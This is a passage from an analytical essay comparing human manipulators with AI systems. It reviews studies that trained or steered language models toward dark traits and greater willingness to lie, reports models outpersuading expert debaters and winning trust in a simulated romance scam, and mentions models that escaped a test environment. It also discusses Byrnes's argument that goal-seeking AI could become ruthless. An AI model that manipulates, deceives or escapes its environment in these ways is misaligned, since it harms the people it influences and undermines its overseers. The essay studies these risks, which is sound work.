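Fraudsters and officers also limit the harm a wrong guess does them, so they need to know less in advance. An officer can make a half-suggestion and withdraw it if the man looks offended, and the con men who let a mark win a little money could watch how he behaved before asking for more. Both used trial and error in place of some prediction. That isn't possible when a mistake can't be undone or when the other person is out of reach, as the mark was once he had gone home to his wife and his banker.

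## Do language models separate reading people from caring about them?

A big-con gang worked on one mark at a time, and a romance fraudster can manage perhaps a few dozen conversations at once. A language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue it, can talk to thousands of strangers simultaneously. Researchers have begun testing these models with some of the questionnaires and tasks that psychologists use to study manipulative people.

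In two studies, researchers made models give much more callous answers to questionnaires, while the models' answers about understanding other people's feelings changed less. But the questionnaires were written for humans, and the answers don't show how well a model can read people. Experiments with real people are more informative. In those, models were more persuasive than expert humans and won more trust than human partners did, apparently without needing to know much about what each person valued.

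### Training on dark-trait questionnaires

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave models a fault so they could study it, as biologists breed mice with a disease. They first had 318 people fill in questionnaires on the dark triad and empathy, judge moral dilemmas, and play games in which they could gamble or lie.

The empathy questionnaire has three parts. The first covers cognitive empathy. The second, "affective resonance", covers sympathy and compassion, so it is closer to empathic concern than to affective empathy. The third, "affective dissonance", covers reactions such as enjoying someone else's pain.

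People high in psychopathy reported less sympathy and more enjoyment of others' suffering. Cognitive empathy scores did not improve predictions of psychopathy or Machiavellianism. People with higher cognitive empathy tended to be more narcissistic, but the analysis that found this link predicted narcissism in new people less accurately than guessing the average would.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, training them further on a few new examples. Each example paired a statement from a dark-trait questionnaire with the most extreme answer. For a statement such as "It is wise to flatter powerful people", the Machiavellian answer would be "strongly agree". The Machiavellian set contained only 36 examples. Afterwards, the models answered the empathy questionnaire, which wasn't in the training data.

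| Training | Cognitive empathy | Affective dissonance (lower means more enjoyment of others' suffering) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 4.64 |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 |

Sympathy scores fell too, and the models behaved worse on other tasks. In dilemmas where a harm would do too little good to justify it, models trained on all three traits together accepted the harm 44% of the time, up from 22%. Given three chances to profit by lying to someone, they lied 1.44 times on average, up from 1.03.

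This looks like the textbook picture of psychopathy, with cognitive empathy intact and concern reduced. But the training was less specific than the labels in the table. On a new dark-triad questionnaire, every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, including the ones trained on psychopathy. The researchers report that training on such short answers made the models worse at following instructions in general. All seven models were behind the leading ones when the paper appeared.

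### Amplifying features inside a model

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed a model without retraining it. As a language model processes text, it produces thousands of numbers at each step. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers down into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable topic or kind of behaviour. Researchers can amplify a feature while the model is writing and see how the output changes.

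Berg and Lulla had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B respond to 140 questionnaire items twice, once in the role of a manipulative person and once in the role of a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two sets of responses. They amplified three of these, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they amplified three other features that they found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". In another condition, they left the features alone and told the model it was a deeply Machiavellian person.

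| Condition | Antisocial choices in 12 scenarios | Callousness | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.38 | 1.77 | 3.92 |
| Features from comparing the two roles | 2.15 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| Features from searching the labels | 1.33 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| Instruction to be Machiavellian | 4.83 | 5.00 | 4.27 |

(All scores run from 1 to 5.)

Amplifying the first set of features made the model more exploitative and callous. Berg and Lulla call its cognitive empathy intact, but it fell by 0.42 points, more than half as much as antisocial choices rose. They report an effect of 10.62 standard deviations for the rise in antisocial choices, a figure that is so large mainly because the model gave nearly the same answers in all five trials. By the same calculation, cognitive empathy fell by about 10 standard deviations, so it is odd to call one effect huge and the other negligible. In raw points,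 callousness changed more than four times as much as cognitive empathy, so the two were partly separable.

The paper's title refers to its other main result, that the model exploited people more but didn't lie more. In one task, the model saw what two options would pay to itself and to a partner, then told the partner which was better. Its pattern of messages was the same in every condition, even when the instructions told it to manipulate others for personal gain, so the task may be unable to detect a change in willingness to lie. When the researchers swapped the payoffs as a check, the model kept recommending the second option, apparently by default.

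Two of the 12 scenarios are better evidence. With or without the amplified features, the model gave the most honest answer possible about hiding a car's defect from a buyer and about letting a colleague take the blame. Its answers to these questions could have changed, because under the Machiavellian instruction the model averaged 4.83 over all 12 scenarios, which is possible only if these two averaged at least 4.

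However, Berg and Lulla classed some other deceptive acts as exploitation or grandiosity. Amplifying the features made the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue and to claim credit for a team's work. In the moral dilemmas, it also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. A swindler who lets the widow go on believing that the government insures his fund is deceiving her, even if he never said so. The features may have left outright lying unchanged, but they affected deception more broadly. Llama-3.3-70B was also among the models that Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned, and the fine-tuned models lied more on average in a similar task.

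### Can a human questionnaire measure a model's empathy?

Both papers report that the models resembled people with dark traits. This is weak evidence that the models could understand people without caring about them, because the cognitive empathy scores don't measure skill any more than people's ratings of themselves do. Neither study gave the models a test, with right and wrong answers, of how well they read people.

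The models may also have been repeating a description from their training text, which presumably included many accounts of psychopaths who read people easily but care about no one. A model playing such a person can repeat this description without being an independent example of it.

The Machiavellian instruction suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. A few sentences of role description produced the most callous profile in the table and raised cognitive empathy above its usual level. Shukla and Upadhyay found that people high in Machiavellianism rate their own cognitive empathy slightly below average. The model's answers were thus closer to the popular idea of a manipulator than to what manipulative people say about themselves. This comparison is rough because it sets a change in one model against a correlation among thousands of people.

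Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem, because Berg and Lulla found their features by comparing two roles. Amplifying those features might just make the model play the manipulative role more strongly. Some of the model's answers are also a poor guide to its choices. Adjusting the other set of features raised its callousness score from 1.77 to 3.00 but didn't make its choices any more antisocial.

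*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily circumstances change a model's dark-trait scores. It used TRAIT, a test designed for language models, instead of human questionnaires. TRAIT presents about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. In each, the model chooses among four responses, two of which are typical of someone high in the trait.

The researchers first told seven models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. They then told the models that the answers would help decide who got a job at a psychological treatment centre, or who got a senior job making decisions that would hurt employees. They didn't say which answers would help. Most models gave fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic answers for the first job and more for the second. When the researchers told the models to appear ruthless, most gave over 70 percentage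 points more Machiavellian and narcissistic answers than they had in private. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently.

A model that gives ruthless answers for a ruthless job may be answering as a person in that job would, rather than faking. Either way, the same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on the paragraph before the questions. Popa and colleagues also cite research in which models agreed with both "I am extrovert" and "I am introvert", and changing the order of the answers changed the scores.

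The models had to work out what the employer wanted, because it wasn't in the instructions. This is a little like level one, knowing what motivates a person, but it involves understanding a type of employer rather than an individual.

### Persuasion without knowing the person

To change a stranger's mind, a model has to do more than describe itself as perceptive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or model arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to.

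The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time and cash prizes to compete for. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, and none scored above the models' average.

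The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

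A model can make many claims about a policy without knowing anything about the reader. But the researchers had told the models to persuade with information, so the experiment couldn't show whether tailoring arguments to each person's values would have worked better. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is only weak evidence that tailoring wouldn't have worked better, because it combines several strategies and relies on the persuaders' own reports.

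We also can't judge a model's understanding by whether people feel understood. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the models' replies, participants' ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by 6.8 points out of 100. The limits may just have left the models less room to show their understanding, and presumably didn't make them worse at grasping what people wrote.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. They gave some models a participant's initial rating and the participant's explanation of it, and trained some on data that included people's age, gender, politics and other characteristics. Personal information made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalizing them added more than one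 point. Instructing models to use facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive than giving them only a basic instruction to persuade.

The researchers also instructed models to use moral reframing, arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds. For example, a campaigner might tell a patriotic voter that clean energy would make the country stronger. Models with this instruction did worse than models with the basic one. They may have misjudged people's values, or this kind of appeal may not suit short conversations about policy.

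A persuader would need information like a participant's own explanation of her view to reach level three, which means knowing why something matters to her well enough to judge new cases. Having this explanation helped the models very little, so they either didn't need it or couldn't use it well. But the comparison may understate the value of knowing the person, because every model could learn about her from what she wrote during the conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, perhaps because it adapted to people's replies or because a conversation has room for more facts.

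In another part of the study, the researchers trained a system to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. The language model then generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made openly available models 2.32 points more persuasive. The models also made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, but at the study's average rate of 0.30 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 points of the gain. Some of the rest could have come from adapting to the individual.

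Training a model to win users' approval could have a similar effect. If some users reward flattery and others don't, the training rewards telling them apart. Level one would be enough for this, because the model would only have to detect who responds to flattery, not why they want it or what they would give up for it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts Hackenburg's small effect with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. But a profile can describe someone's personality correctly without showing how she would choose between her church and her granddaughter.

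Models can also persuade people to give money. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave about 15p more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. The researchers had told the model to use the same approach with everyone, giving facts about what a donation achieves. This works at level one for people in general, since most people would like their donation to do some good.

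Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the models had found arguments people would still endorse after reflection (level four), the effect should have lasted longer, although people forget good arguments too.

### A week of texting

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance fraud that ends in a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level workers, most of whom were survivors of human trafficking. One survivor said that workers had to learn each victim's age, job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then decided whether to continue. Another had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job the operation chose because most men wouldn't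 ask much about it.

These workers are poor examples of understanding without caring. Many deceived people under threat of violence, so they may have cared about the victims and had no safe way to stop.

Once a victim trusted the worker, senior staff took over to get the money. Insiders said this stage required improvisation and careful reading of emotional cues, and they considered it too important to leave to AI. Getting the money may require more understanding of the victim than the weeks of friendly messages do. AI was already routine for those messages. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies.

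In the researchers' next experiment, 22 volunteers spent a week texting with two partners they believed were people. One was a language model, and the other was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers reported more trust in the model, and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner.

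These percentages represent ten people who complied with the model and four who complied with a human. Each volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much the two groups overlapped. If all four also complied with the model, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only three did, it would arise about 7% of the time. The model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. Real scammers also have far more practice than the human partners had.

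The model won this trust with little information about the volunteers. Each morning, the software gave it an invented life story, a plan for the day, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. It sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself again, but volunteers readily accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." One volunteer called it "a very good listener". A scam-compound worker who takes over a victim using a colleague's notes starts with much the same information.

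Installing a free app also requires little sacrifice. The model didn't have to predict what a volunteer would do when two things she cared about conflicted, as it might have to if the request were for her savings. So its success is evidence of level one at most.

### Predicting what one person would choose

Even a very persuasive model may understand little about the people it persuades. Researchers could test whether it understands someone's values by having it predict that person's choices in new cases, as they could with psychopathic prisoners. The system that picked the best of 12 replies predicted only how much each person's opinion would change.

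A fair test would also have to separate knowledge of one person from knowledge of average opinion. Researchers could give a model twenty of the widow's past decisions, with her reasons, and ask it to predict her choices in new conflicts between her values. They could then replace her decisions with a different widow's and ask the model to make the same predictions. If it predicts the first widow's choices equally well both times, it was relying on what widows usually do rather than her history.

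Without this comparison, a model could look much more perceptive than it is. If 80% of widows would keep a difficult promise to a dead husband, a model that predicts this of every widow will be right 80% of the time but wrong about every widow who would break it.

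## How far does the comparison with human manipulators carry to AI?

Until researchers run a test like that, anyone arguing that an AI could understand what people value without caring about it has to rely on the example of human manipulators.

People who call AI systems psychopaths mean different things by it. Mind Matters' *All AI's Are Psychopaths* (2020) complains that AI, unlike a small child, never asks why anything matters, which would be a failure of understanding. The L.A. Times' *AI companies are creating 'all-powerful psychopaths.' Maybe not a great idea?* (2026) is about conduct. It was written after OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, and it lists law-breaking, deceit, recklessness and lack of remorse. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher quoted there, sees no evidence of malice and thinks that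 is the worrying part, because goal-driven systems can be dangerous without it. Lulla's college, USC Dornsife, uses "sociopathic" for models that suggest amoral courses of action. The argument from con artists is about an AI that understands people well and is indifferent to them, which none of these sources discusses.

### The argument in steps

1. Some people exploit others skilfully without caring about them.
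2. Their skill rests on a model of what their victims value.
3. An instrumental predictor would build a model at least as good.
4. So an AI could come to understand what people value without caring about it.

| Claim | Human evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some people exploit others skilfully without caring about them | Prisoners with high scores on Hare's checklist report less concern for others, and con men made a living by robbing people they had befriended | Nobody picked the prisoners for their skill or measured the con men's concern |
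| Their skill rests on a model of what their victims value | Big-con gangs had to judge how much a particular man would risk | Most frauds rely on what nearly everyone wants, and email fraudsters let victims select themselves |
| An instrumental predictor would build a model at least as good | None, because this is a claim about AI | Language models persuade strangers well, but apparently without knowing much about them |

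The evidence of indifference comes mostly from prisoners, while that of skill comes mostly from con men. The argument depends on people who are both indifferent and skilled, and researchers haven't clearly identified any.

Even if they had, "at least as good" would be a low standard. An AI that only matched con men would have level one and a little of level two, but someone who hears that an AI "understands human values" will probably imagine level three or four.

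Larsen would exclude psychopaths from the argument. In an Aeon essay that a blog reposted as *TOUGH BEAT FOR EMPATHISTAS* (2026), he writes that people diagnosed with psychopathy have no empathy deficits. In the studies with stricter statistical methods, 94.77% of results were null, which he thinks is about as close as science gets to proving a negative. The studies are too small to support that claim. Even if he is right, the argument still holds, because it requires only a lack of concern. People with psychopathy would then feel what others feel about as much as anyone does, and some of them swindle people anyway, which should discourage anyone who hopes that an AI with empathy would be safe.

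### Byrnes on ruthless planners

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls future AIs sociopaths for reasons that have almost nothing to do with human sociopaths. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he notes that people expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to do things like run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. Random actions would never achieve this, so an ASI must have some way to find the right ones, and he thinks only two ways work in practice. The first is consequentialism, which he defines as wanting a particular future and searching for actions that bring it about. The second is imitation, where a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it.

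A system that searches for any action that achieves its objective will find ruthless ones too. Byrnes thinks such a system could turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to forcibly drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". The swindler who mistook the widow's guilt for fear of getting caught had misunderstood her, but an AI could understand exactly what honesty means to her and still aim only to avoid getting caught.

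Byrnes treats language models separately. He thinks they get nearly all their abilities from imitating human text, and since most people aren't ruthless, he doesn't expect the models to be ruthless by default. But he also thinks imitators can't get far beyond what people already know, so either language models will stay imitators and never become superintelligent, or somebody will turn them into consequentialists. He imagines sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they would develop new sciences, as humans did starting from nothing. To do that, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this method would have to be consequentialist and would slowly dilute whatever they had learned from people.

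A commenter on the essay objects that humans invented writing and science by pursuing goals, and that social instincts kept them from doing so ruthlessly. A model that starts out imitating people might keep something like those instincts as it learns to pursue goals. The commenter also points out that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, so today's models may be less purely imitative than Byrnes assumes.

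Studies of prisoners could do little to refute or confirm Byrnes's argument, because it depends on how algorithms work. The argument is about caring, and it implies only that a ruthless planner would learn as much about people as helps it, which might be a lot or very little.

Byrnes's explanation of why most people aren't ruthless does depend on psychology. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he proposes that the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward". When you talk to a friend and you are paying attention to each other, her pleasure feels good to you and her displeasure feels bad. You get the same reward from imagining what she would think, so you can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the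 rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them.

Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths may lack Approval Reward. Agents trained by reinforcement learning would also lack it unless their programmers put it in, and nobody knows how to do that. Language models behave to some extent as if they had it because they imitate people who do, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether this would last in more powerful models. He thinks the obvious default for an agent without Approval Reward would be to treat people as mechanisms to operate, like car engines.

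Approval Reward is a hypothesis, and psychopathy doesn't fit it well. Byrnes says that Approval Reward also makes people seek status and credit and avoid blame, so someone without it should care about admiration only for what it can get him. But Hare's checklist for psychopathy includes grandiosity. At most, then, people with psychopathy might lack part of what Byrnes describes.

### Perspective-taking as an option

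The comparison can also be applied to AI by starting from the dot task, in which an avatar's view distracted highly psychopathic prisoners less than it distracted other prisoners. On this reading, people with psychopathy can choose whether to consider other minds, so a psychopathic swindler can ruin someone without having to think about what it is like for her.

The dot task may only measure attention, so it may not show that an AI would be safer if it considered people's perspectives all the time. Such an AI might just be a better swindler, since the man at the church can watch the widow's face through the whole service and still rob her.

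The idea also fits language models badly. Inferring the writer's state of mind often helps a model predict the next word, and the model is trained to predict accurately whether or not anyone benefits from the prediction. The idea makes more sense for a planning agent that has to decide what is worth thinking about.

### "Amoral yet rational"

Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, narrows the newspaper comparison to AI agents that choose whatever action best achieves a given goal and "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive. Both are "amoral yet rational", in that they lack guilt, compassion and empathy but are good at finding means to their ends. However, a person with psychopathy could in principle have these emotions, whereas there isn't enough evidence that any AI feels anything.

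Nerantzi uses the comparison to test views about criminal responsibility. Courts hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes, while most scholars deny that an AI could be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. Anyone who agrees with both the courts and the scholars has to find some other relevant difference between psychopaths and AI, such as the capacity to suffer.

Her view of what psychopaths understand makes them poor evidence for the argument from con artists. She thinks we need experience of pain to understand what harming someone means, and she describes the typical psychopath of philosophy as someone who could never appreciate what matters to other people. She begins with Jack Abbott, a convict diagnosed as a psychopath, who wrote that he knew many emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". If she is right, psychopaths lack both concern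 and deep understanding, so they can't show that an agent could have the understanding without the concern. However, some of her evidence comes from Blair's early experiment on moral and conventional rules. That experiment looks much weaker since a later study used a test that prisoners couldn't do well on by condemning everything.

Briefly's *Are AIs Really Psychopaths?* quotes a reply to Nerantzi from *Psychology Today*. Its author finds the analogy plausible at first glance, but points out that people can program an AI to follow moral rules. For example, they could program a self-driving car to save a group of children by hitting a telephone pole, which would kill the driver. The car would follow a calculation without any moral feeling. According to Briefly's summary, an AI that can't grasp consequences emotionally may also cause unforeseen harm.

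The car example doesn't help much with language models, because their developers don't write most of their behaviour as explicit rules. The point about unforeseen harm matters more here because, on that view, missing feelings leave a gap in what an AI knows as well as in what it wants. The quoted claim that nothing ever feels morally wrong to a psychopath goes well beyond the evidence.

### Safe without caring

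The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less worried than Byrnes about AIs whose motives are unlike ours. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he accepts that an AI could know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks the order in which it learns things matters. Evolution couldn't give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. An AI learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, before later training shapes its motives, and he thinks this makes its motives more likely to be built around those concepts.

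People with psychopathy also hear about honesty from early childhood, from people who want them to be honest, and some still become pathological liars. This is a reason for caution about AI, but the comparison isn't close, because parents have much less control over a child's motives than developers have over a model's training.

Carlsmith also argues that a safe AI doesn't need to share our values. It would be very dangerous to let an AI with slightly wrong values remake the world, but he thinks we should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. The motives behind those refusals could be quite alien. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes.

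A bank clerk who doesn't care about a widow can still refuse to move her money without her signature, but his reason for refusing matters. Mounk, in *Abigail Marsh on Psychopaths (Rerun)*, recalls someone telling him that a sociopath may avoid hurting people just because he might go to jail. A clerk like that is safe only as long as he expects to get caught. Carlsmith wants AIs that reject going rogue in itself, whatever they expect to happen. He admits that an AI might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out, and that relying on the refusals of alien minds smarter than us would be extremely dangerous.

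Such an AI could also get by with less understanding of the people it serves. The clerk can avoid stealing from the widow without knowing why her church matters to her. But if she asked him to manage her savings as she would want, and he could then no longer reach her, he would need to know.

### Where an AI differs from a con man

People with psychopathy share many ordinary drives, so they can often understand someone by imagining themselves in that person's place. An AI may have no feelings to draw on, so the existence of very perceptive con men doesn't prove that a mind without human drives could understand people as well. This difference weakens the argument that an AI would understand us deeply, but it also gives us less reason to expect the AI to care. Imagining someone's pain tends to make people want to help, and an AI that worked out the same facts from a theory might never want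 to.

Level four could be especially hard for such an AI. Byrnes thinks the desires we endorse are roughly those that would impress our friends and idols. He expects an agent without Approval Reward to keep its goals when it reflects on them, so it couldn't predict the widow's second thoughts by imagining its own. It would have to find out whom she admires and infer from that which desires she would endorse.

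A language model may understand better than any con man why people in general hold their values. A fraudster who thinks about his victim only when he wants something from her won't learn much about her friendships. In its first stage of training, a language model has to predict sermons, memoirs of divorce and accounts of family quarrels over a dead man's tools, whether or not the knowledge will ever be useful. In such texts, people explain why things matter to them, which is what someone needs to know at level three.

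That doesn't mean the model understands the widow. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, connects AI's apparent empathy with the "wisdom of the crowd". A model can learn from the crowd what most widows feel, but not what this widow has never told anyone. Later training could also bring back the fraudster's blind spots, because rewarding a model only for sales does little to improve abilities that don't help it sell.

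A model can also learn stereotypes from text. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a study in which researchers asked models to play people with dark traits. The models gave almost the same answers whether the character was Machiavellian, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic, even though the researchers had explained the differences. The characters' regard for moral norms was close to zero, lower than any real person's. Playing a character differs from predicting a particular person, but a model that stereotyped widows in the same way would misjudge any widow who was unusual.

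People with psychopathy may understand less than they could because they are impulsive. The psychologist Abigail Marsh told Mounk that they have difficulty sticking to plans and keeping promises, and that their antisocial acts are sometimes obviously poorly planned. They also seem to learn poorly from punishment. In a 2004 experiment, Blair and colleagues showed participants a series of numbers and let them choose whether to press a key for each one. Pressing won points for some numbers and lost points for others. Psychopathic participants learned from the wins as well as other participants did, but they kept pressing for numbers that lost points, even when the losses were large.

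A con man who learns like this would keep using a pitch that offends people. An AI doesn't have to be impatient, and training can correct its errors as readily as it reinforces its successes. Psychopathic prisoners are therefore a poor guide to how much an uncaring agent could understand. Nerantzi's patient, subclinical psychopaths would be a better guide, but researchers have studied them in much less depth.

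Con artists can also avoid people they find hard to read. An AI running scams could do the same more easily, but an AI that had to influence everyone in a country couldn't skip them.

The AI would also have to be right for much longer than a con man, who may need only one signature. Suppose that steering the widow for several years means predicting 100 of her decisions, and the AI has a 95% chance of being right about each. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have a 90% chance of getting them all right, it would need about a 99.9% chance on each decision. Knowing what she usually does wouldn't be enough, because over those years her values would come into conflict in new ways and she would change her mind about some of them.

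This exaggerates the difficulty, because an AI could recover from most mistakes, and it might not need to predict her at all. The gang that staged a boxer's death arranged things so that almost any man would run. An AI with enough power could do the same to the widow, or drug her, as in Byrnes's example. So an AI would need deep understanding most if it depended on people's willing cooperation and couldn't control their circumstances. It would then be more like an intelligence officer with an informant than like a swindler.

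### Two explanations of shallow understanding

An AI that needs deep understanding won't necessarily be able to get it without caring. Whether it could depends partly on why exploitative people seem to understand their victims so shallowly. (That they do is mostly an inference from how little their methods require.)

One explanation is that deep understanding requires caring, so the swindler can't learn why the church matters to the widow unless he comes to care about her, or at least about the church. If so, that would be reassuring about AI, because an AI that understood us deeply would also care about us, and an indifferent one would keep making mistakes. The other explanation is that exploitation doesn't require deep understanding, and the swindler stops learning about the widow once he knows enough to rob her. In that case, an indifferent AI with a reason to learn more could do so.

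In a weaker version of the first explanation, caring matters only because it makes people pay attention. A friend notices which hymn makes the widow cry because he is fond of her, but a stranger would notice too if he were paid to. This version offers little reassurance about AI, since training can make a model attend to such things whatever it cares about.

Studying psychopaths alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that an uncaring person who needs only a quick success will understand others only shallowly. Researchers would also have to study people with ordinary empathy who influence others for a living, and uncaring people whose work requires them to know someone well.

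| Group | If depth requires caring | If exploitation never demanded depth |
|---|---|---|
| Street fundraisers with ordinary empathy | Could be deep or shallow | Mostly shallow |
| Family advisers with ordinary empathy | Could be deep | Mostly deep |
| Street hustlers who don't care about their marks | Shallow | Mostly shallow |
| Intelligence officers who don't care about their informants | Shallow | Deep in at least some cases |

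If the fundraisers knew their donors no better than the hustlers knew their marks, we could no longer blame the hustlers' ignorance on their lack of concern. We already have a hint of this from *The Real Hustle*. Its presenters gave their victims' money back, so they presumably had some ordinary decency, yet they took it by knowing little more than what people want. This suggests that conning people requires very little understanding, but it doesn't show that an uncaring person could understand more.

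Testing the intelligence officers would be decisive. Researchers could give each officer the prediction test proposed for language models, with his informant in place of the widow. They would also need a better measure of concern than a questionnaire, such as whether the officer would give up his own money to spare the informant a loss. Officers who misread people probably don't last long in the job, so those who remain would be an unusual group. But even a few who were reliably accurate on a second test and reliably indifferent would be enough to refute the claim that deep understanding requires caring.

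Finding no indifferent officers who reach level three would be harder to interpret. If researchers tested 100 and none reached it, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such officers do. They still wouldn't know whether any other indifferent officer could reach it, let alone whether an AI system that had learned about people in a completely different way could.
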